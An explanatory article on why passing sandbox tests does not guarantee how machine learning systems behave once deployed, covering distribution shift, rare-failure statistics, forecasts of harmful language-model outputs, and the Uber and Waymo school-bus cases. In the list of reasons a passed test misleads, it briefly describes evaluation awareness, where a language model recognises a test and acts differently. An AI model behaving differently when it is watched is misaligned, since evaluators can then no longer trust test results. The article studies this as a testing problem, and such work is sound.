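# Sandbox testing of machine learning systems and why it can miss how they behave once deployed

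## What a sandbox test is and what passing one shows

A sandbox test is a trial of a computer system in an isolated environment, where the system can run without affecting the real world. The environment may be a simulator, a closed driving course or a fixed collection of examples with known answers. Developers of machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, rely on such tests when deciding whether a system is ready for release. Some systems that pass still behave unexpectedly after release. One cause, and the familiar explanation, is that the test was too small, but several other causes would remain even with a larger test of the same kind.

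Suppose a county wants a road sign that lights up when a deer is on the road ahead. Engineers collect 10,000 photographs from roadside cameras over one summer and label each one "deer" or "no deer". They train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on 9,000 of the photographs and test it on the other 1,000. It labels 980 correctly. The county switches the sign on in September, and on the first foggy morning the classifier outputs "no deer" for frame after frame while deer stand in the road. The engineers had calculated the 98% accuracy correctly, but they had measured it only on summer photographs.

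### From software sandboxes to test sets

In software development, a sandbox is a testing environment that keeps untested code away from "production", the live servers and data that customers depend on. A programmer who wants to change how an online shop calculates discounts tries the change on a copy first. The copy has to be enough like the real system for the test to be informative, with the same settings, for example, and a database with the same structure. Some companies also open sandboxes to outside developers, who can use PayPal's, for instance, to test purchases without moving any money.

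So a sandbox has two jobs. It keeps the system away from the world, and it stands in for the world. For a discount calculator these hardly conflict, because the calculator's world consists of database entries, and anyone can copy a database. For a system that drives a car they conflict badly, because nobody can copy a city. Developers build partial stand-ins instead, and the word "sandbox" stretches to cover them. A simulator computes a road and the traffic on it. A closed course supplies real tarmac and real physics, with very little of the traffic. A fixed test set, like the county's 1,000 photographs, is the barest sandbox of all, since nothing in it reacts to what the system does. (A *regulatory* sandbox, in which an authority lets a firm try out a product under supervision, is a different thing and can involve real customers.)

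A stand-in's fidelity and coverage both matter, and it can have one without the other. *Fidelity* is how closely the test environment reproduces the responses of the real one. *Coverage* is the share of deployment situations, weighted by how often they occur, that the test data represent well enough to support a judgement. A simulator could offer every kind of weather but get the grip of a wet tyre wrong, which is good coverage with poor fidelity. The closed course has good fidelity but poor coverage.

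A sandbox seems to need fidelity only in the respects that the test's conclusion depends on. A wind-tunnel model of an aeroplane, for example, needs the right shape but does not need seats. The account of failure in *How simulations fail*, by Grim, Rosenberger and colleagues, gives an important place to the aspects of a simulation that its makers *intend* to correspond to the target. The paper treats the old complaint that simulations are "doomed to succeed", meaning that one can use them to prove anything, as a minority view.

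### Written rules and learned rules

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules. If a shop gives 10% off orders above 50 euros, a line of code does that, and a colleague can read the line, ask what happens at exactly 50, and correct it if needed. Reading the code is therefore an important check alongside testing.

A learned classifier has no such line. Training starts from a general-purpose formula with a very large number of adjustable values and nudges those values, example after example, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The result is a rule of some sort, since it assigns an answer to every possible photograph, but nobody wrote it, and its values don't read as "antlers" or "four legs". Researchers can recover parts of such a rule with effort, but people mostly learn about it by feeding it photographs and looking at what it does. They therefore have to rely more on tests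 for a learned system than for written software, which they can also check by reading the code.

Readable code also fails when conditions change around it, so the contrast shouldn't be overstated. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, quote an engineering textbook on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Software crashed the primary flight computer shortly after launch, and the backup had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The cause was code left over from the Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need in that phase of flight. Still, people had written that code, so engineers could point to the fault in it afterwards, whereas the county's engineers have only a few million numbers to examine after their foggy morning.

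### The assumption behind a test score

A learned system goes through three stages that matter for testing. *Training* fits the rule to examples. *Held-out testing* measures the rule on examples the developers kept out of training; without this step, a program that had only memorised its training examples would look perfect. *Deployment* is use by real people or in real surroundings, outside the test environment.

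Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. The county's engineers shuffled their 10,000 photographs before splitting them, so the 1,000 test photographs are a fair sample of the whole set. The 98% result is therefore a fair estimate, give or take about one percentage point, for more photographs from the same source, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for photographs from anywhere else.

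The word for "the pile", suitably idealised, is *distribution*: the range of situations a system meets, together with how often each occurs. A test score carries over to deployment only on the assumption that deployment cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. (The system might do just as well elsewhere, because the rule it learned happens to be a good one. But then the reason for believing so has to come from somewhere other than the score.)

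In symbols, let x be an input, here a photograph, and y the correct answer for it. P_test(x, y) is the probability that a test case consists of input x with answer y, and P_deploy(x, y) is the same probability for a case in deployment. If f is the classifier, its error rate under test conditions is

error_test = Σ P_test(x, y) · [f(x) ≠ y]

where the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. To get the deployment error, replace P_test with P_deploy. The classifier is the same in both formulas and only the weights differ. If the weights agree, the error rates agree, and that is the entire mathematical licence for carrying a score from one place to the other. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in deployment.

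The weights can move in more than one way, and it helps to split the joint probability into factors to see how.

- *The inputs change.* Write P(x, y) as P(x) · P(y | x): how often a photograph turns up, times how likely each answer is given that photograph. Fog changes P(x) and leaves P(y | x) alone. A foggy photograph of a deer is still a photograph of a deer, but the test contained none like it. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
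- *The frequency of outcomes changes.* Now split the other way, into P(y) · P(x | y). Suppose half the test photographs contained a deer, while on the actual road one frame in a hundred does, and the classifier is right 98% of the time on both kinds. In the test, 490 of its 500 warnings were correct. Out of 10,000 frames from the road, it catches 98 of the 100 deer and also raises 198 false alarms, so two warnings in three are false. Its accuracy is still exactly 98%. This is label shift, and a headline score can hide it completely.
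- *The relation between input and answer changes.* In November the county decides that a deer on the grass verge should also trigger the sign. The same photograph that had the answer "no deer" in July now has the answer "deer". Here P(y | x) itself has moved, which is concept shift, and a whole class of answers has become wrong without any change to the camera, the weather or the classifier.

A test's coverage limits what its accuracy score shows about deployment. Suppose 5% of the photographs in deployment are foggy and none of the test photographs were. The 98% accuracy applies only to the other 95%, which contributes 93.1 percentage points to overall accuracy. The test didn't measure how the system handles fog, so the foggy photographs could add anywhere from zero to five points, putting overall accuracy between 93.1% and 98.1%. That range is for the average over a year. On a foggy morning,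 every photograph is foggy, and accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Failures with a common cause tend to happen together, and an average hides this. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman on what happens to robotaxis when all the traffic lights in a city go out. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars copes, the other 20 are in trouble at once, during the emergency. Human drivers make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver. Koopman argues that computer drivers lose that independence.

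A percentage is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it was measured. A claim of "98% accurate" should specify, for example, that the photographs came from these cameras, in summer, with deer in half of them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to claims about automated driving. It treats the users, environments and conditions behind a measurement as part of the claim, whereas people commonly add them later as a qualification. The paper also gives reason not to rely only on counts of failures in deployment. A company whose cars drive more miles, or harder ones, will report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. Data from real use come from the right surroundings, but people often collect them for another purpose, such as regulatory compliance, so they may not support the comparison someone later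 wants to draw.

### Why a passed test may mislead

Distribution shift accounts for a large part of the trouble but not for all of it. Here are the main reasons why a system might pass and then disappoint:

- The test had too few cases. A thousand photographs will probably not contain a failure that happens once in 100,000.
- The cases were of the wrong kind. Another million summer photographs would say nothing about fog.
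- The data fit several rules. If every deer in the collection appeared at dawn, "dawn light" predicts the labels as well as "deer" does, and the score cannot reveal which one the classifier learned. The technical term is underspecification.
- The environment was unfaithful. Perhaps the engineers also simulated the drivers, and the simulated drivers braked whenever the sign lit up. Real drivers who have seen a few false alarms stop braking.
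- Nobody measured the behaviour that mattered. The test counted right answers and did not time them, and a warning that lights up after the car has passed is useless.
- The system recognised the test. A deer classifier can't do this in any interesting sense. A language model, which reads its instructions, may pick up signs that it is in a test and act differently, an ability or tendency that researchers call evaluation awareness.

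More data of the same kind is the natural remedy only when a test has too few cases. If the cases are the wrong ones, the test needs different data, which somebody must first think to collect. An inaccurate simulator can generate a billion cases overnight, all with the same flaw, and the large number may make people overconfident.

Testers can't add a measurement for unmeasured behaviour unless they know what to measure. *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Alderson, 2019) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between situational and fundamental surprises. A *situational* surprise is compatible with what people already believed, and they could have modelled or measured it. A *fundamental* surprise overturns a belief about how things work, so people can't define in advance what to watch for or write a test for it. Fog on a road is situational because the engineers knew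 that fog exists, and photographs taken over an autumn would have fixed the test. Even afterwards, it is often hard to tell which kind of surprise has occurred, since almost any failure looks foreseeable once it has happened.

### Doyle's catch

Well before the current generation of AI, engineers had noticed how far a demonstration can be from a working system. Writing about aircraft, the Internet and other networked infrastructure, the operations researcher Alderson and the control theorist Doyle observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The ability to predict how devices would behave together once deployed lagged far behind. The safety researcher David Woods later named this observation *Doyle's catch*. He described it as a gap between the demonstration and the real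 thing, and added that a system needs enough robustness to close that gap.

Alderson and Doyle argue that demonstrations are easy because making something work under ideal conditions takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work under varied ones. Their best example compares a virtual building with a physical one. In a virtual world such as the online game Second Life, a building needs only a layout, an appearance and a single uniform material. A physical building with the same layout also needs load-bearing and waterproof parts, insulation, and systems for power, water and heat. Nearly all of these additions are there because of weather, wear and accidents, and visitors see hardly any of them. A visitor to the virtual building can therefore see that it functions and easily miss that it isn't robust.

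They also insist on specifying what a system is robust to. They call a property of a system robust if it doesn't change under a stated set of perturbations, so the word means very little until someone names both the property and the perturbations. The accuracy of the county's classifier, for example, was robust to swapping one summer photograph for another, but not to fog.

Simulation can still work well for some systems, despite Doyle's catch. Alderson and Doyle give the example of the Boeing 777, whose designers relied heavily on modelling and simulation. By their account, it had flown for more than a decade without a fatality. They call the 777 a *bounded* system because its builders know all the parts and connections before assembly. The Internet is unbounded because any device that follows the standard interfaces can join. Alderson and Doyle do not trust simulation to validate open networked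 infrastructure of this kind. A learned system in public use looks more like the Internet in this respect, since no one has a complete list of the inputs people will give it.

Woods has made a broader version of this point for decades. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* (2021), he describes *brittleness*, a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge a system's boundaries. He complains that people keep dismissing it because they expect the next advance in algorithms to remove it. His examples are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the Texas energy collapse of 2021. Neither was a machine learning failure, so they support a claim about complex engineering in general but don't show how far better learning methods can extend those boundaries.

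Another way to close the gap is to restrict the deployment to conditions that match the test. Engineers call the set of conditions in which a system should operate reliably its *operational design domain*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that most deployed autonomous systems still work under substantial constraints of this kind, even those described as "real-world". The county could sensibly do the same by switching its sign off in fog, but something would have to detect the fog. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does the right thing for the wrong situation. The deer classifier has no output for photographs unlike those it was trained on, so the county will need a fog sensor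 or a person to detect fog, and someone will have to test that as well.

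## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even if the county's engineers collect new test photographs that match the road exactly, in every season and all weather, the test may have too few cases to contain a rare failure. Unlike with most other causes of a misleading pass, engineers can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much testing would be enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose the sign's software sometimes freezes. The engineers run it on 1,000 photographs and it never freezes. This result limits how high the freeze rate could plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

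Let p be the probability of a freeze on any one photograph. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a freeze is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

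p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the freeze rate at 0.3%, or one in 333 photographs, after a thousand trials without a freeze. The engineers need 30,000 such trials to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what it was reasonable to believe about the rate before the test.

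If there is one freeze during testing, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and if there are two, it rises to about 6.3. The formula also requires independent trials. If the 1,000 photographs were 100 bursts of ten nearly identical frames, the number of independent trials is closer to 100, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.3%.

### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the US road death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

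They then imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Google's actual fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

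Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. Showing that the cars match the human rate takes 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The imaginary fleet could drive those distances in two months and one month, respectively.

But 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more realistic or more ambitious goals, all at 95% confidence:

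| What the driving should establish | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| A death rate near the human one, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A death rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower, with a 50% chance of detecting this | 5 billion | 225 |
| The same, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 518 |
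| The same with an 80% chance, if the rate is really 5% lower | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

Showing an improvement takes so long because the number of deaths in the test is subject to chance. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven (the square root of 43 is 6.6). The gap of 11 deaths is therefore barely large enough to pass a 95% test, and half the time the count will be too high for the test to detect the improvement. Safer cars leave fewer deaths to count, but a smaller improvement over human drivers is even harder to detect because it narrows the gap. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known and say that allowing for uncertainty in it would require even more miles.

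The journal article gives the same figures as Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, but adds that a test lasting years may need even more miles, because developers will improve the cars during it and the early miles will have tested an earlier version.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates of billions of miles come from a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, and the approximation is reasonably accurate at 5 billion miles, where 43 deaths are expected. But it is inaccurate for very safe cars. If their death rate is 80% lower than that of human drivers, RAND's approximate formula gives 177 million miles as enough to show that they are safer. That is too few, because the exact formula requires 275 million miles even if nobody dies.

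People have also objected to the small fleet. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones pointed out in December 2025 that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure silly. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a car's record will gradually show how safe it is once it is in mass use, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what could justify allowing mass use in the first place. Strigini compares this with certifying airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most types were safe, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

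Fleets have grown, and NetChoice, a trade association, says the robotaxi company Waymo has driven 220.6 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.36 per 100 million miles, still a little above RAND's benchmark. This calculation also assumes that the same car drove all those miles in the same conditions. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* notes that every software update or change in where the cars drive may invalidate earlier experience.

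### Counting what was known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven and ignores everything else known about the car. Strigini thinks this is unrealistic, since nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to expect it to be safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, including Strigini, 2020) shows how to take those reasons into account.

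Zhao and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the *prior*, and updates it as the miles accumulate. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior that have little evidence behind them. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less than a full prior. The assessor sets an engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and states a confidence that the car has achieved it. They then find the most pessimistic prior compatible with this statement.

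For a test without deaths, that worst case is simple. It places the good possibility exactly at the goal, ε, and the bad one just above the rate p that the assessor hopes to rule out. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely with the good car than with the bad one. If the prior confidence is θ, then after n such miles

odds that the car is good enough ≈ θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(p − ε))

If p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is one hundredth of p, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs 69 million miles of driving to reach 95%. That much driving raises the odds from 9 to 1 to the required 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. An assessor who starts only 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, so reaching 95% requires a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

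The formula also shows that the reduction in test miles comes from the prior. Someone who starts at 50% confidence needs about 273 million miles, nearly the same as in the RAND calculation (although the two kinds of "95%" mean different things). Someone who starts at 95% doesn't need to drive at all. The Bayesian argument therefore replaces much of the road testing with whatever evidence justified the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car and contains no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. Simulated driving could add to the confidence if there is reason to trust the simulator. But 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, before it has been on a public road, is still a strong claim, and a company might be tempted to choose the number because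 it gives the desired answer.

If the assessor's only stated belief concerns the goal, the method cannot support a claim better than the goal, however many miles are driven. Deaths during the test also raise the required mileage more than they do in the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues take RAND's case of a 20% improvement and suppose that 43 people die during the test. The classical calculation then requires 5 billion miles, while theirs requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

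They also consider a company that replaces version A of its car, which has driven 69 million miles without a death, with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's whole record counts for B. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs another 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than A needed from scratch, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in A but has only a comparison for B. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

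Strigini and Bev Littlewood had made the basic point about airliners in 1993. The flying done before certification adds almost no support to a claim that the probability of an accident is one in a billion per hour. Strigini's summary in 2025 was that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence there was before it.

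### The chance of meeting something new

In the examples so far, the engineers knew which failure they were looking for. A different calculation estimates how often a system will encounter a *kind* of situation that its test did not include.

Suppose the engineers sort 1,000 photographs by situation: a lone deer at dusk, two deer behind a parked van, and so on. Some kinds turn up dozens of times, and 120 kinds turn up exactly once. *Good-Turing estimation*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next photograph shows an unseen kind at about

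f₁/n = 120/1,000 = 12%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once.

If you draw one photograph at random from the pile of 1,000, the chance that its kind appears nowhere among the other 999 is exactly 120 in 1,000, because 120 of the photographs are the only example of their kind. The next photograph from the road is in nearly the same position relative to the full 1,000, so the chance that it shows a kind not yet in the pile is about 120 in 1,000.

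The estimate does not show which kinds are missing or how many, and the classifier may handle many of them well. It also assumes that the next photograph comes from the same source as the others, so it would not have helped the engineers anticipate fog.

### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends this idea from situations missing from a dataset to those with too few examples. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability, in deployment, of all situations with fewer than τ examples in the data, where τ is a chosen minimum. When τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a situation that is not in the data, which Good-Turing estimates.

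Overall accuracy then splits into two parts, as it did for clear and foggy photographs. If B is the blind-spot mass,

accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy where data are sufficient + B · accuracy in the blind spot

Pal and colleagues call this a coverage-imposed ceiling. However, the equation doesn't imply a ceiling unless we specify the accuracy in the blind spot, because a rule that generalises well could be right there too.

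Their striking result is that about 95% of deployment probability lies in situations with fewer than five examples. They found it both in motion data from wearable sensors and in hospital records, and they take the agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning. The datasets are small: 1,674 short recordings from the wearable device and 275 hospital admissions. (A second set of motion data has 1,533 recordings, from two people.)

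The blind-spot mass depends on how finely one divides the situations. It ranges from zero if all recordings count as one situation to 100% if each counts as its own. The 1,674 wearable recordings cover 12 activities, an average of about 140 each, so dividing by activity alone would give a figure far below 95%. In the second motion dataset, Pal and colleagues went from 14 activities to 44 situations by adding the sensor's tilt, and to 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Even 78 situations with four recordings each would account for only 312 of the 1,533 recordings, or 20%. To reach 95% on the wearable data, they must have divided the recordings into at least about 400 situations. The hospital figure comes from sorting 275 admissions by a detailed diagnosis code, which also leaves most groups tiny.

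The 95% is the share of the existing data that falls into small groups. It is not a Good-Turing estimate, because Pal and colleagues computed their results from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything unseen. The figure can still help someone decide where to collect more data if the groups differ in ways that change how the system behaves. The match between the two domains is weak evidence of anything general, since grouping the data differently would have changed the number in either one.

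### A million tests and a billion uses

Chatbots make the problem of rare failures worse, because people use them so much more than anyone can test them. Take a failure that happens once in ten million uses. The chance that it appears at least once in a million tests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure happens once in 10 million uses, developers who run a million tests will miss it about nine times out of ten. In a billion uses, it will happen about 100 times. Under the rule of three, a million tests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The same arithmetic limits what developers can detect by replaying past conversations through a new model.

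A harmless failure may be acceptable if it occurs 100 times in a billion, but even one occurrence may be too many if the failure is giving instructions that help someone make a weapon.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to avoid huge tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful. A query that has never produced a harmful answer can still have a measurable probability of doing so, and this probability is much higher for some queries than for others.

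The forecast then takes five steps.

1. Draw a small set of queries, perhaps 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Rank the queries and keep the ten highest scores. The top query out of 1,000 stands for the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the second for the riskiest 2 in 1,000, and so on.
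4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the fraction of queries at or above it on the other.
5. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line in step 4 comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. For a broad class of distributions, the far tail has a simple shape, whatever the middle looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight.

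Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 0.4 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Riskiest query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 1 in 8,300 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1 in 420 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 1 in 58 | forecast |

No query in the test was likely to fail, but a deployment with 100,000 queries should include one that fails about once every 58 times it is run.

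To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of just the tail. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Errors averaged 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of 50.

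The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect them to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the line that far out. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so chance in the original sample can change its slope. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, but a model could give the same information in many other words.

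The largest assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they study only a change in the number of queries. People trying to misuse a model will adapt to it, and ordinary users will find new uses for it, so the riskiest query in deployment may come from a part of the distribution that the test never sampled.

### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

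Estimating elicitation probabilities for whole answers, rather than for one fixed sentence, normally means asking each question thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of repetitions needed by using *importance sampling* in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce a particular answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

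In benchmark tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling of that size would find no failures 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also asked five small, safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without using any trick to bypass the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions produced something harmful. Over 10,000 attempts per question, 74% of the questions produced something harmful at least once. Some of that rise may come from errors by the language model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of questions as having produced a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.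 Their method also requires access to a model's internal values, and they tested it only on single questions, not on long conversations or models that reason before answering.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% when the question was reworded. A developer could ask the original question 100,000 times and probably see no failure, but a user who happened to phrase it differently would get a harmful answer about once in five attempts. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrased questions predicted the risk in the other 70% well, but both groups came from the same questions and the same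 paraphrasing model.

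## Driverless cars and stopped school buses

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported the following year that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

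The engineers could have foreseen this, since people are well known to cross roads in the wrong place. More miles of test driving might have exposed the gap sooner, but somebody would still have had to change the design. Uber had also put a person in the driver's seat to take over if the software went wrong, but she was looking at her phone. The safety of the test depended on both the software and the supervisor, and they failed at the same moment. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

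Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, says the company operates in 15 American cities and mentions closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads among the steps it takes before expanding. Waymo's cars nevertheless began passing stopped school buses in 2025.

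### An old feature and a new prediction method

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, though the rules for wide roads vary. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of such a bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

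The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October with only a media report of this one incident. But Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

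More cases soon emerged in Austin, Texas, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Atlanta's schools knew of six.

Waymo gave its explanation in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

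On this account, the cars detected the buses, but two parts of the software interacted badly, and engineers could easily have missed the fault by testing either part separately. For example, a new prediction method might be more accurate than the old one on recorded traffic but make the car drive worse at a bus stop. To find the fault before release, engineers would have had to run the complete software in front of a stopped bus and keep the bus there long enough for the car to stop waiting. A million more miles of ordinary traffic would have helped only if they included such stops.

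On 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of its cars, Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up the first case the company later linked to this fault. Engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

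### Violations after the fix

Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district disagreed in a letter of 20 November, which listed five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told it that the updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout took until 17 November and some cars were still running the old software. Later violations are harder to attribute to the old software. On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

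Waymo's recall report doesn't describe the validation. If engineers replayed the known cases and checked that the cars now stayed stopped, they tested whether they had removed the fault they had identified. Passing that test would show that the cars handled school buses properly in general only if this fault had caused all the violations. It may not have caused them all. According to Blad, Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the new prediction method can't have caused any that happened before the August release.

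In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that the session was a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and that it was reviewing the results. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said two or three more violations followed. Waymo may not have had time to turn the data into new software by then, so those violations are weak evidence about whether the session was useful.

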